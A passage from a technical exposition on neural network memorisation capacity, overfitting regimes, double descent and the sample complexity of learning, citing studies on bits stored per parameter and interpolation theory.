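A better minimum may still exist even when these checks pass. Effective model complexity therefore depends on the network, the training procedure and the data, and it can be far below what the architecture could fit.

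The team used four image collections (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and three tables of census, credit and forest records. These are small for the purpose, so they also generated ImageNet-20MS, a set of 20 million synthetic images in ten classes, with a diffusion model. They tested fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which slide the same small filters across the whole image) and vision transformers (which cut the image into patches and treat them as tokens). They trained the networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the entire training set; stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch; Adam and AdamW, which adapt the step size for each weight; and Shampoo, which also uses approximate curvature information.

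### Random labels and correct labels

On ImageNet-20MS, the networks fitted far fewer randomly labelled images than they had weights, whereas a linear regression can usually fit one example per coefficient. The number of images the networks fitted still grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, as it does for linear regression.

With correct labels, convolutional networks fitted more images than they had weights, while fully connected networks still fitted fewer. This is probably because correct labels follow a pattern. A network that has learned the pattern already classifies most new images correctly, so fitting them takes little extra capacity.

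The same reasoning helps to explain the study's best-known result. For each configuration, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues computed the percentage increase in effective model complexity when correct labels replace random ones, and compared it with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. Networks with a larger increase tended to have a smaller gap, with a correlation of $-0.93$ for convolutional networks and $-0.87$ for fully connected ones. The increase is therefore a good predictor of generalisation, but it is less useful as an explanation, because generalising is what lets a network fit more images when their labels are correct.

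Storage space alone does not set the limit for random labels either. A random label from 100 classes carries 6.6 bits, twice as many as one from ten classes, so a network that had run out of space should fit fewer images as the number of classes grows. But when Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues varied the number of classes in CIFAR-100 by merging them at random, more classes made random labels easier to fit and correct labels harder. They suggest that with few classes, random labelling forces the network to give the same label to many images that look nothing alike.

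### What raises or lowers the limit

Convolutional networks fitted more images than vision transformers or fully connected networks of the same size. They did so even with random labels, so their advantage can't come only from generalising better. Adding layers also used weights more efficiently than widening layers, with both real and random labels.

SGD and Shampoo fitted more images than full-batch gradient descent when the labels were correct, but not when they were random. The advantage on correct labels is a little surprising, because the randomness of SGD is commonly thought to restrain the network. The lack of an advantage on random labels suggests that SGD fits more by finding solutions that generalise, not by storing more in the weights.

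ReLU networks fitted more data than networks with the smoother, saturating tanh activation, even though training found minima for both. Weight decay reduced the amount of data the networks could fit, as did label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, improved generalisation without reducing that amount.

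Two experiments that changed how networks were parameterised showed that ordinary training leaves capacity unused. In the first, subspace training, the optimiser adjusted only the coordinates within a random low-dimensional slice of weight space. Convolutional networks trained this way fitted significantly more images per trainable parameter than with ordinary training, whether the labels were correct or random. The second experiment replaced each 32-bit weight with four 8-bit weights. The resulting networks fitted one randomly labelled image for every four weights, or 32 bits of storage. Each ten-class label contains 3.3 bits, so this is about 0.8 bits of label information per weight.

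In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained convolutional networks of eight widths on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. With random labels, the width needed to fit the images grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.35 to 0.48, depending on the batch size and learning rate. Because the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, the number of weights needed grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.7 to 0.96, fairly close to the proportional growth that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues saw.

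The two studies disagree about whether random noise is easier to fit than the original images. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that it was, in line with the 2016 experiment. Attri and Guth found that random pixels were the hardest case and needed the widest networks. But they stopped every run after 100 epochs, and some of the runs on random pixels were unstable. In those runs, the limit was probably due more to the training than to the network.

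### Counting in bits

An image with one of ten labels and a page of random text each count as one example, but a network must store very different amounts of information to fit them. To compare them, we need to count bits. In *How much can language models memorize?* (first released in 2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026) count bits for transformers that predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

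They train on strings of $T$ tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of $V$. Nothing can compress such a string below $T \log_2 V$ bits on average without information about that particular string. A language model assigns the string $x$ a probability $p(x)$, and a standard coding method can use the model to write $x$ in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. The number of memorised bits is the saving:

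$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; T\log_2 V + \log_2 p(x)\big).$$

For example, a string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. If the trained model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, it encodes the string in 64 bits, so it has memorised $704 - 64 = 640$ bits.

The strings must be random because a model trained on ordinary text can also save bits by learning English, which would be hard to separate from memorising the training examples. Random strings contain no language to learn, so every bit saved on them comes from memorisation. The total number of bits saved over the training set rises as the set grows, then levels off. Morris and colleagues take the highest total as the model's capacity, and estimate it at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style transformers. A 32-bit weight could in principle hold nearly nine times as much.

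Other studies measure storage differently or train networks on other data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained similar transformers, with one million to 500 million parameters, on biographies of invented people. Each person's birth date, birthplace, university and other attributes contain 47.6 bits of information, and the names add a few more. After training on each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits of these facts per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3.

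*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest transformer that recalls every fact in a set. The facts are random triples such as "Paris, capital of, France", with one token for each entity and relation. For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, the smallest transformers found store 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

The lowest figure comes from Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). Their two-layer transformers have only about 5,500 to 21,000 weights and learn one random label for each random four-token input. A straight line fitted to the measured capacities has a slope of 0.785 bits per parameter, or 0.830 if it has to pass through the origin.

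Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, apply the method of Morris and colleagues to adapters. A LoRA adapter leaves a trained model's weight matrices frozen and adds to each a product of two thin matrices, so only the thin matrices are trained. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in the first thin matrix. Tan and colleagues count bits per trainable weight. To check the method, they also trained all the weights of their small model and got 3.95 bits, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues report for 32-bit training.

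| Study | What the network stores | Longest training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random token strings | 1,000,000 steps | about 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | random token strings | 256,000 steps | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA on a small model | random token strings | 256,000 steps | 2.0–3.4 |
| Tan and colleagues, rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5 | random token strings | 16,000–64,000 steps | 2.0–2.5 |
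| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts in biographies | 1,000 exposures per fact | 2.0–2.3 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random triples, all recalled | 40,000 exposures per fact | 2.04–2.19 |
| Song and Ye | one random label per input | 5,000 epochs | 0.785 or 0.830 |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the spread comes from training time. Allen-Zhu and Li's best models stored about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact, and about 1 with 100. When Tan and colleagues lengthened training from 16,000 to 256,000 steps, the figure rose from 3.04 to 3.95 for the full model and from 1.35 to 2.03 for an adapter on the attention layers. All their figures were still rising at the end, by 2 to 7% for each doubling of training time, so they are lower bounds.

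The width needed for $N$ facts also depends on tuning. Basareh and colleagues found that it grew only like $\log N$ when they searched over learning rate, batch size, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, but roughly as $N^{0.75}$ when they tuned just the learning rate and batch size.

Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay and with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that weight decay reduces the amount of data a network fits, so it could well be part of the reason for Song and Ye's low figure. Training time can hardly be the main reason, since Song and Ye allowed up to 5,000 epochs. Their networks are also tiny, and they did not measure capacity without weight decay and dropout, so nobody knows how much each factor contributes.

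The definitions differ in at least three ways, one of which is whether the network has to fit everything. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, on sets of different sizes. The adapter stored 98% of the bits in 800 strings, or 1.01 bits per trainable weight. With 3,200 strings it stored only 54% of the bits, but this was 2.22 bits per weight. With 6,400 strings it stored nothing measurable. Requiring a near-perfect fit would have halved the measured capacity. Effective model complexity requires a perfect fit, so it tends to give lower figures than the peak number of memorised bits.

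Fitting the training data perfectly also becomes slow long before a network reaches its capacity. In Song and Ye's experiments, the time to reach 99% training accuracy grew exponentially with the fraction of the estimated capacity that the labels took up. Their fitted curve gives about 37 epochs when the labels take up a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they take up half.

The two methods also treat mistakes differently. The formula above counts a badly predicted string as zero, whereas Song and Ye let a badly predicted label count as negative. Their labels carry 6.8 bits each, so a label to which the network gives a probability of one in a million subtracts 13 bits from the total.

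The third difference is which weights to count, which can change the answer greatly. The largest fact set of Basareh and colleagues has 49,920 facts, totalling about 700,000 bits. The smallest transformer that memorised it has 4,617 weights in its attention and feedforward layers, and about 316,000 in the table that gives each token its vector. That is 2.2 bits per weight if we count all the weights, but 152 if we leave out the table, as many studies of model size do. A 32-bit weight can't hold 152 bits, so the table must store most of the information.

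Another of their experiments supports counting all the weights. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the vocabulary from 9,217 tokens to 192, which shrinks the table. The necessary width rose from 6 to 45, but with all weights counted, the bits per weight fell only from about 2.2 to 1.8.

The tasks differ too. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, but their models also had to learn the English sentences around them. The capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when the training data had seven junk tokens for every useful one and the models saw each fact 100 times.

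Capacity depends on where the weights are, even when the task, the number of weights and the definition of capacity are the same. Tan and colleagues compared adapters with about 37,000 weights each. Those on the feedforward layers stored 3.06 bits per weight, and those on the attention layers stored 2.03.

The frozen part of the network can also limit how much an adapter can store. An adapter on a randomly initialised model stored 0.71 bits per weight because the frozen output layer was scaled so low that the model could not give any token a probability above about 2%, not because the model lacked learned features. Adding one trainable number that multiplied the outputs raised the figure to 3.23, higher than for the same adapter on a model pretrained on Wikipedia text.

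### Where over-parameterisation begins

Unlike the number of coefficients in linear regression, the number of weights in a neural network does not determine whether the trained network can fit any set of labels.

The fully trained small model of Tan and colleagues has 2.2 million weights and a capacity of 3.95 bits per weight, enough to store about 12,400 random strings. At that point it can store no more, even though it has 178 weights per training string. If each token counts as an example, the same model has fewer than three weights per example. The transformer with 49,920 facts has six weights per fact if we include the token table, but only one weight for every eleven facts if we don't. A convolutional network with fewer weights than training images can fit them all when the labels are correct, but fail to fit the same images when the labels are random.

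We can still call a network over-parameterised when it has more weights than training examples, but that doesn't tell us whether training will fit the data. We can find out directly by training the network on that data. To test whether it could fit arbitrary labels, we have to shuffle the labels and train again.

A network that could memorise its training set may use little of that capacity. In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) estimated a network's effective number of dimensions from how fast its test loss falls as the training set grows. By their measure, a linear model with $P$ well-determined coefficients scores $P/2$. A convolutional network with 298,542 weights, trained on CIFAR-10, scored about 5,800, or 1.9% of its number of weights. Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how much capacity a network used in bits. They trained an adapter with 2.2 million weights on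 2,000 correct additions of three-digit numbers, then compared how well it compressed those answers with how well it compressed the answers to additions it had not seen. After correcting for differences in difficulty, they found that it had stored only about 193 bits specific to its training examples.

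## When does fitting the data bring the network close to the target?

Suppose that the target on $[0,1]$ is the zero function and that the training set consists of ten noiseless examples, at $x = 0.05, 0.15, \dots, 0.95$. The three-neuron network

$$g(x) = 5{,}000\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.48) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.52)\big)$$

fits all ten exactly, but between 0.48 and 0.52 it has a spike that reaches a height of 100. Larger output weights would make the spike higher still, so an exact fit alone puts no limit on the error between the data points.

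DeVore and colleagues show that if a network fits the data as well as any in its family, then, in a suitable norm, its distance from the target is at most $2\mu + 1$ times the distance from the target to the family. Near-universality makes the second distance small. The factor $\mu$ measures how poorly the data distinguish the functions in the family from one another. Once a network has at least as many weights as there are data points, its family generally contains functions like $g$, which are zero at all the data points but not elsewhere, so $\mu$ is infinite. A finite bound then requires a further assumption about the target and the network.

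### A bound from the spacing of the data

The spike has a slope of 5,000, so a limit on slopes rules it out. Suppose the target $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the network $g$ has Lipschitz constant $M$. Suppose also that the network is within $\tau$ of the target at every data point, and that every point of the domain is within $h$ of a data point. For any $x$, let $x_i$ be the nearest data point. Then

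$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - g(x_i)| + |g(x_i) - g(x)| \le \tau + (L + M)h.$$

With $L = M = 1$, $\tau = 0.01$ and $h = 0.05$, the error is at most 0.11 everywhere. The ten points above achieve this value of $h$. The error can reach the bound midway between two data points 0.1 apart, if the target rises from 0 to 0.05 while the network falls from $-0.01$ to $-0.06$.

The same spacing is far more expensive with ten inputs. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, a grid with ten positions along each axis has $h = 0.05$, and it contains $10^{10}$ points. No other arrangement needs fewer, because each point covers a small cube of side 0.1, which is only $10^{-10}$ of the volume. (The next section asks whether any other learning method could manage with less data.)

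If the fit is exact and $M = L$, the bound is $2Lh$, which is within a factor of two of the best possible. When all the labels are zero, the target at the point farthest from the data could be as high as $Lh$ or as low as $-Lh$, so even the best guess can be wrong by $Lh$. DeVore and colleagues show more generally that any function that fits the data and belongs to the target's class has at most twice the error of the best guess.

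The difficulty is that we choose neither $M$ nor the function that training returns. For a ReLU network, the product of the weight matrices' norms is an upper bound on $M$, because a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. However, this bound can be much larger than $M$.

### Adding noise

Suppose the labels are $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A network that interpolates these labels misses the target by $|\varepsilon_i|$ at each data point, so its uniform error can't go to zero however many examples there are. Its slopes also grow as the examples get closer together. If two examples are $2h$ apart and their noise is $+\sigma$ and $-\sigma$, its slope between them must be about $\sigma/h$ to fit both. The term $Mh$ therefore stays at about $\sigma$ even with more data.

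An interpolating network can still be close to the target on average if the regions where it is wrong are small enough. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by how their expected loss on new data behaves as the number of examples $n$ goes to infinity. For squared loss, the lowest achievable value is the variance of the label noise, $\sigma^2$, because the new labels are noisy too.

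- In benign overfitting, the loss tends to the lowest achievable value.
- In tempered overfitting, it tends to a higher but finite value. For classification, this value must also be below the error rate of guessing.
- In catastrophic overfitting, it grows without limit or, for classification, tends to the error rate of guessing.

Fitting a polynomial of degree $n - 1$ through $n$ noisy points is catastrophic, while joining the points with straight lines is tempered. At a fraction $t$ of the way between two points, the noise in the straight-line prediction is $(1-t)\varepsilon_i + t\varepsilon_{i+1}$, which has variance $\sigma^2\big((1-t)^2 + t^2\big)$. The average over $t$ is $\tfrac23\sigma^2$, so the loss approaches $\tfrac53\sigma^2$. Copying the nearest example's label is also tempered, with a loss of $2\sigma^2$.

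More inputs make this kind of interpolation less harmful. With $d$ inputs, we can divide the domain into simplices (triangles for two inputs, tetrahedra for three) with data points at their corners, and interpolate linearly within each. The same calculation gives an excess loss of $2\sigma^2/(d+2)$, or $0.17\sigma^2$ for ten inputs. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) gives a geometric explanation for classification. If only one corner of a simplex has the wrong label, the interpolant is wrong only on a smaller copy of the simplex at that corner, with sides half as long. This copy takes up $2^{-d}$ of the volume, which is half for one input but less than a thousandth for ten.

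For a fixed number of inputs this is still tempered, but some interpolants are benign. *Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) describes one that averages the labels of the $k$ nearest examples, with weights that go to infinity as $x$ approaches an example. At each example, its own label gets all the weight, so the fit is exact. Elsewhere, the noise of many labels averages out, so the graph follows the target closely apart from a thin spike at each example. If $k$ grows at the right rate, the excess loss for a Lipschitz target falls like $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. Ignoring constants, an excess loss of 0.1 requires $10^6$ examples for ten inputs. The error can therefore vanish on average even though the slopes at the spikes make the spacing bound useless. In classification, the spikes become small islands of wrong answers around mislabelled examples. Mitra compares these to adversarial examples, which are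 inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

### When linear models can absorb noise

These methods average or join up labels directly, whereas a neural network fits its weights. The closest model we can analyse fully is linear regression with more features than examples. Infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs, and any other exact solution has an extra component perpendicular to all of them, which makes its norm larger.

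Suppose there are 100 training examples, with one informative feature of variance 1 and 10,000 irrelevant features of variance 0.0001 each. Together the irrelevant features can fit any 100 labels, so the model fits the noise exactly. On a new input, their contributions nearly cancel. The excess loss is only about $0.02\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. Half of it comes from the irrelevant features and half from the error in estimating the informative feature's coefficient.

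Mallinar and colleagues use an approximate formula that covers this example and many others. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the $i$-th feature, and let

$$\ell_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}, \quad \text{with } \kappa \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \ell_i = n.$$

Here $\ell_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how fully the model learns the $i$-th direction. For large $n$, the minimum-norm interpolant has an expected loss of about

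$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{n - \sum_i \ell_i^2}.$$

The loss is infinite if the model learns $n$ directions fully and ignores the rest, because the sum of squares is then $n$. If it instead learns a little in each of many more than $n$ directions, the sum of squares is much smaller than $n$ and the noise does almost no harm. In the example, the weak features have $\ell_i \approx 0.0099$, the sum of squares is 1.96, and the loss is $1.02\sigma^2$.

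The formula also applies to kernel regression, which is linear regression on a usually infinite list of features. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, defines these features implicitly. Their variances are the kernel's eigenvalues, and how fast they decay determines the kind of overfitting:

| Eigenvalues | Overfitting | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| $i^{-1}\log^{-\alpha} i$, with $\alpha > 1$ | benign | no well-known kernel |
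| $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$ | tempered, with loss $\alpha\sigma^2$ | Laplace kernel |
| $i^{-\log i}$ or faster | catastrophic | Gaussian kernel |

Bartlett and colleagues had already proved in 2020 that overfitting can be benign in linear regression, and had shown that this is most robust when the number of features grows faster than the number of examples. Adding a fixed ridge penalty, a multiple of the squared norm, to the training loss makes all these kernels benign, but the fit is then no longer exact.

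For the Laplace kernel, $e^{-|x - x'|/w}$ with a fixed width $w$, the exponent is $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$. The excess loss is then $\sigma^2/d$, or a tenth of the noise variance for ten inputs. The derivation is not rigorous, because it treats the features as if they were independent Gaussians. For one input, it correctly predicts that the overfitting is tempered, but the excess is $\tfrac23\sigma^2$ rather than the predicted $\sigma^2$, because the Laplace interpolant joins neighbouring points with nearly straight lines.

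### Double descent

The formula also shows what happens if we keep the 100 examples, start with only the informative feature, and gradually add the weak ones. While there are fewer features than examples, the model is ordinary least squares, which learns every direction fully.

| Number of features | Excess loss, in multiples of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | infinite |
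| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 |
| 10,001 | 0.02 |

The loss peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the number of features equals the number of examples, and falls beyond it. This pattern is called double descent because the loss usually also falls at the start, as the first useful features are added. This example has no first descent because the only useful feature is added first. The one-feature model is still the best in the table, but choosing it would require knowing which feature matters.

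The peak comes from large coefficients. At the threshold, only one solution fits the data, even if its coefficients are enormous. With more features, many solutions fit, and some can have smaller coefficients. Suppose a single label is 1 and every feature has the value 0.1. One feature needs a coefficient of 10, whose square is 100. A hundred features need coefficients of only 0.1 each, and the squares add up to 1. As Belkin points out, enlarging a family of functions can lower but not raise the smallest norm among those that fit the data. This helps if functions with a small norm have the kind of smoothness that the target has.

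Belkin and colleagues observed this in 2019 for networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay fixed at random values. On a subset of the MNIST handwritten digits, both the test error and the norm of the trained weights peaked at the threshold. As the networks grew wider, both approached the values for regression with a Gaussian kernel.

The table of eigenvalues lists that kernel's overfitting as catastrophic, which is compatible with double descent. Double descent describes what happens when we add features and keep the data fixed, while the three kinds of overfitting describe what happens when we add data. A second descent therefore doesn't show that the overfitting is benign.

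### ReLU networks

The kernel results also apply to very wide networks in the lazy training regime, where the weights barely change and the network behaves like a linear model in its weights. The corresponding kernel is the neural tangent kernel. For fully connected ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere, its eigenvalues decay like those of the Laplace kernel, so the theory predicts tempered overfitting that becomes milder as the input dimension grows.

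There are fewer proofs for networks outside this regime. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) considers classifiers with one hidden layer, trained to interpolate data from a simple distribution with noisy labels, using losses with exponential tails. It proves that their overfitting is tempered for one input and benign in high dimension. Mallinar and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Frei and colleagues that interpolating networks with one hidden layer can come close to the optimal error on certain distributions. That proof requires the number of examples to grow at most in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas in ordinary data sets the number of inputs stays fixed as examples are added.

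Mallinar and colleagues tested this case in 2022. They sorted CIFAR-10 images into animals and vehicles, flipped a fraction of the training labels, and trained large convolutional networks until they fitted every label. As the training set grew, the test error levelled off above zero, at a value that rose with the fraction of flipped labels. The same happened with small fully connected networks on an artificial task with ten inputs, where the correct label was always the same and even slight label noise stopped the networks from learning it. None of the data sets was large, so the limiting errors are extrapolations.

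When training was stopped early, networks classifying photographs of the house-number digits 0 and 1 approached zero test error as the data grew, even when many labels were flipped. In a regression task with five inputs, a network with four hidden layers came close to the lowest achievable loss early in training. Its test loss began to rise once its training loss fell below the noise variance, the point at which near-interpolation begins.

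### Stopping short of an exact fit

Wang and colleagues calculate what near-interpolation costs in ridge regression, for Gaussian inputs whose variances decay like $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$. Their formulas simplify when there are many more features than examples. Let $u$ be a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the ridge penalty rises. Then, for large $n$,

$$\text{training loss} = \sigma^2\,\frac{(1-u)^2}{1 - (1 - 1/\alpha)u}, \qquad \text{test loss} = \frac{\sigma^2}{1 - (1 - 1/\alpha)u}.$$

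Setting $u = 1$ gives an exact fit and the loss $\alpha\sigma^2$ from before. Solving for $u$ at other training losses gives the following values, all in multiples of $\sigma^2$:

| Training loss | Test loss, $\alpha = 1.25$ | Test loss, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| 0.25 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 1.19 | 1.71 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 2 |

Fitting half of the noise variance costs much less than fitting all of it, and the difference is larger when the variances decay faster.

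However, the coefficients become very large. Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed training loss below $\sigma^2$, the expected squared norm of the coefficient vector grows at least as fast as $n^\alpha$. Fitting the noise in $n$ examples requires about $n$ directions, and in most of these the inputs vary only by about $n^{-\alpha/2}$. Features this small need coefficients whose squares are of order $n^{\alpha-1}$, and about $n$ of these squares add up to order $n^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1.75$, ten times as much data multiplies this lower bound by 56.

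A linear model's Lipschitz constant, for ordinary Euclidean distance, is the norm of its coefficient vector. The $M$ in the spacing bound therefore grows at least like $n^{\alpha/2}$, which is faster than $\sqrt n$. But $n$ points in a cube with $d$ inputs can't bring $h$ below the order of $n^{-1/d}$, so with two or more inputs, the term $Mh$ would grow with $n$ for a network with such an $M$. The test loss still stays finite, because the large coefficients belong to directions in which new inputs, like the training inputs, hardly vary. The $\tau$ in the spacing bound is also stricter than the training loss here, since it is the largest error against the noiseless target and not an average error against noisy labels.

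Test-loss bounds that use only the norm fail in the same way. The best known such bound for exact interpolants, by Koehler and colleagues (2021), is proportional to the squared norm divided by $n$. Wang and colleagues note that nobody had extended it to near-interpolants, but a bound of the same form would grow at least like $n^{\alpha-1}$. They conclude that a useful bound must depend on the data, though they don't rule out every bound that holds uniformly over a family.

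Belkin gives another reason to doubt the usual bounds. Suppose we replace 80% of the labels in a two-class problem with coin flips. Even the best classifier then disagrees with at least 40% of new labels, and guessing disagrees with 50%. An interpolating classifier has no training errors, so a bound on the gap between training and test error must be at least 0.4 to be correct and below 0.5 to be useful. The constants and logarithmic factors in general bounds make them much too loose to fall in this range. Yet in experiments Belkin and colleagues published in 2018, interpolating regression with a Laplace kernel stayed very close to the best possible error at this noise level.

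Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks with one and five hidden layers on data from the same linear model, and stopped them early. As in ridge regression, the trade-off between training and test loss was worse when $\alpha$ was larger. They found the same pattern with neural tangent kernels on two real data sets, about forest fires and stock prices. The network experiments used only linear targets, and no one has proved that trained networks follow the linear formulas.

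### Consistent deep classifiers

A learning method is consistent if its expected loss tends to the lowest achievable value as the data grow, so benign overfitting is consistency combined with interpolation. *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2022) proves that benign overfitting occurs in some neural networks. These are fully connected classifiers without biases, and their inputs lie on the part of a sphere where no coordinate is negative. The proof first lets the width go to infinity, where training is equivalent to using the neural tangent kernel, and then lets the depth go to infinity.

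The result depends on the activation function $\varphi$, scaled so that $\varphi(z)^2$ has mean 1 for a standard Gaussian $z$. If $\varphi(z)$ has a non-zero mean, as it does for ReLU, the network gives every new input the most common label in the training set. (This holds for every activation function of this type that anyone had analysed, with one borderline case still open.) When the classes are balanced, this is no better than guessing. If both $\varphi(z)$ and its slope $\varphi'(z)$ have mean zero, the network copies the label of the nearest example, which is tempered. If only $\varphi(z)$ has mean zero, the network weights each training label by roughly $1/|x - x_i|^\alpha$, much like the spiky interpolant above, with

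$$\alpha = -2\,\frac{\log\big(\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(z)]^2\big)}{\log \mathbb{E}[\varphi'(z)^2]}.$$

The classifier is consistent when $\alpha$ equals the dimension $d$ of the sphere's surface.

For $d = 2$, the cubic $\varphi(z) = \big(z^3 + (\sqrt6 - 3)z\big)/\sqrt{12}$ works. Its squared mean slope is $1/2$ and its mean squared slope is 2, which gives $\alpha = 2$. The spikes come from how the layers change the similarity $s = x \cdot x'$ of two inputs. Each layer changes $s$ to $(s + s^3)/2$. Identical inputs keep $s = 1$. For nearly identical inputs, the gap $1 - s$ doubles at each layer, so a gap of $\delta$ takes about $\log_2(1/\delta)$ layers to become large. The similarity starts to halve at each layer only after that. The pair therefore ends up about $1/\delta$ times as similar as a pair that was far apart from the start. Since $\delta = |x - x'|^2/2$, the weight is proportional to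 $1/|x - x'|^2$.

As depth grows, the similarity between any two different inputs shrinks to zero, and so does the network's output away from the training data. This makes the network useless for regression, but classification depends only on the sign of the output.

The poor result for ReLU is specific to this limit. *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that wide and deep ReLU networks can be consistent too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues left open whether interpolating networks of finite width and depth can be consistent. Mitra notes that such a network would have to grow with the data. Convergence may also be very slow. Mitra and Sire found in 2021 that, for classifiers with singular weights of this kind, the error approaches its limit only logarithmically in the number of examples.

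## How many samples are needed to find a good approximation?

For a target with ten inputs and Lipschitz constant 1, the grid in the previous section used $10^{10}$ samples to guarantee a uniform error of about 0.1. Even an ideal method needs almost ten million ($5^{10}$) noiseless samples for the same guarantee, because its error at any point can be as large as the distance to the nearest sample.

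Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, proved that learning a function can require vastly more samples than there are weights in a network that approximates it, whatever learning method we use. A function that 1,000 weights can describe may therefore need far more than 1,000 samples, whereas $n$ samples are enough to determine a polynomial of degree $n-1$ in one variable. The name "theory-to-practice gap" comes from Adcock and Dexter, whose trained networks fell short of the theoretical rates.

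### A spike between the samples

The proof hides a spike where no sample can detect it. With ten inputs, a spike centred at $y$ is

$$s(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{10} \Lambda(x_j - y_j) - 9\Big), \qquad \Lambda(t) = 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t + \tfrac18) - 16\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - \tfrac18).$$

The function $\Lambda$ is a tent with height 1 at $t = 0$ that falls to zero at $t = \pm\tfrac18$. The sum exceeds 9 only where all ten tents are positive, so $s$ is zero outside a cube of side $1/4$ around $y$ and rises to 1 at the centre. The function $s$ is a network with two hidden layers and only 92 non-zero weights.

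Suppose a learning method can take a million noiseless samples anywhere in the domain. If we divide the domain into $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ cubes of side $1/4$, at least 48,576 of them have no sample inside. If the target is the spike placed in one of these empty cubes, every label is zero. The labels are also all zero if the spike is upside down, so the method returns the same function $g$ for both targets. At the centre of the cube, one target is $1$ and the other is $-1$, so $g$ is off by at least 1 for one of them. The zero function, which requires no data, has an error of 1 for both.

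Choosing each sample based on the earlier labels doesn't help, because every label is zero until a sample hits the spike. Random sampling doesn't help much either. Suppose we cut the domain into $5^{10}$ smaller cubes and put a spike, narrowed to fit, in one of them at random, with a random sign. Any million points then miss the spike with probability about 90%, so the expected error is at least 0.89. Since this is an average over the possible spikes, at least one spike must give an expected error that large, even if the method is randomised.

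Specifying the spike takes only 21 bits, 20 to pick one of the $4^{10}$ cubes and one for the sign. It is hard to find by sampling because almost every sample is zero, and a zero rules out at most one cube.

### The gap in the uniform norm

Grohs and Voigtlaender state their theorem about rates for a class of functions defined by how well networks approximate them. The number of inputs $d$ and the maximum number of hidden layers $D \ge 2$ are fixed. In a simple version, a function $f$ on the unit cube with values between $-1$ and $1$ belongs to the class $U^\alpha$ if, for every $P$, some ReLU network with at most $D$ hidden layers and at most $P$ non-zero weights, each between $-1$ and $1$, approximates $f$ with a uniform error of at most $P^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ is the parametric rate. With $\alpha = 2$, ten times as many weights reduce the guaranteed error by a factor of 100.

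A learning method $A$ chooses $n$ points, receives the exact values of $f$ there and returns any function $A(f)$. The best error it can guarantee is

$$e_n = \inf_A \; \sup_{f \in U^\alpha} \|f - A(f)\|.$$

The sample rate is the largest $\beta$ for which $e_n$ falls like $n^{-\beta}$. Computing time is unlimited, so the result applies to stochastic gradient descent and to any better optimiser invented later.

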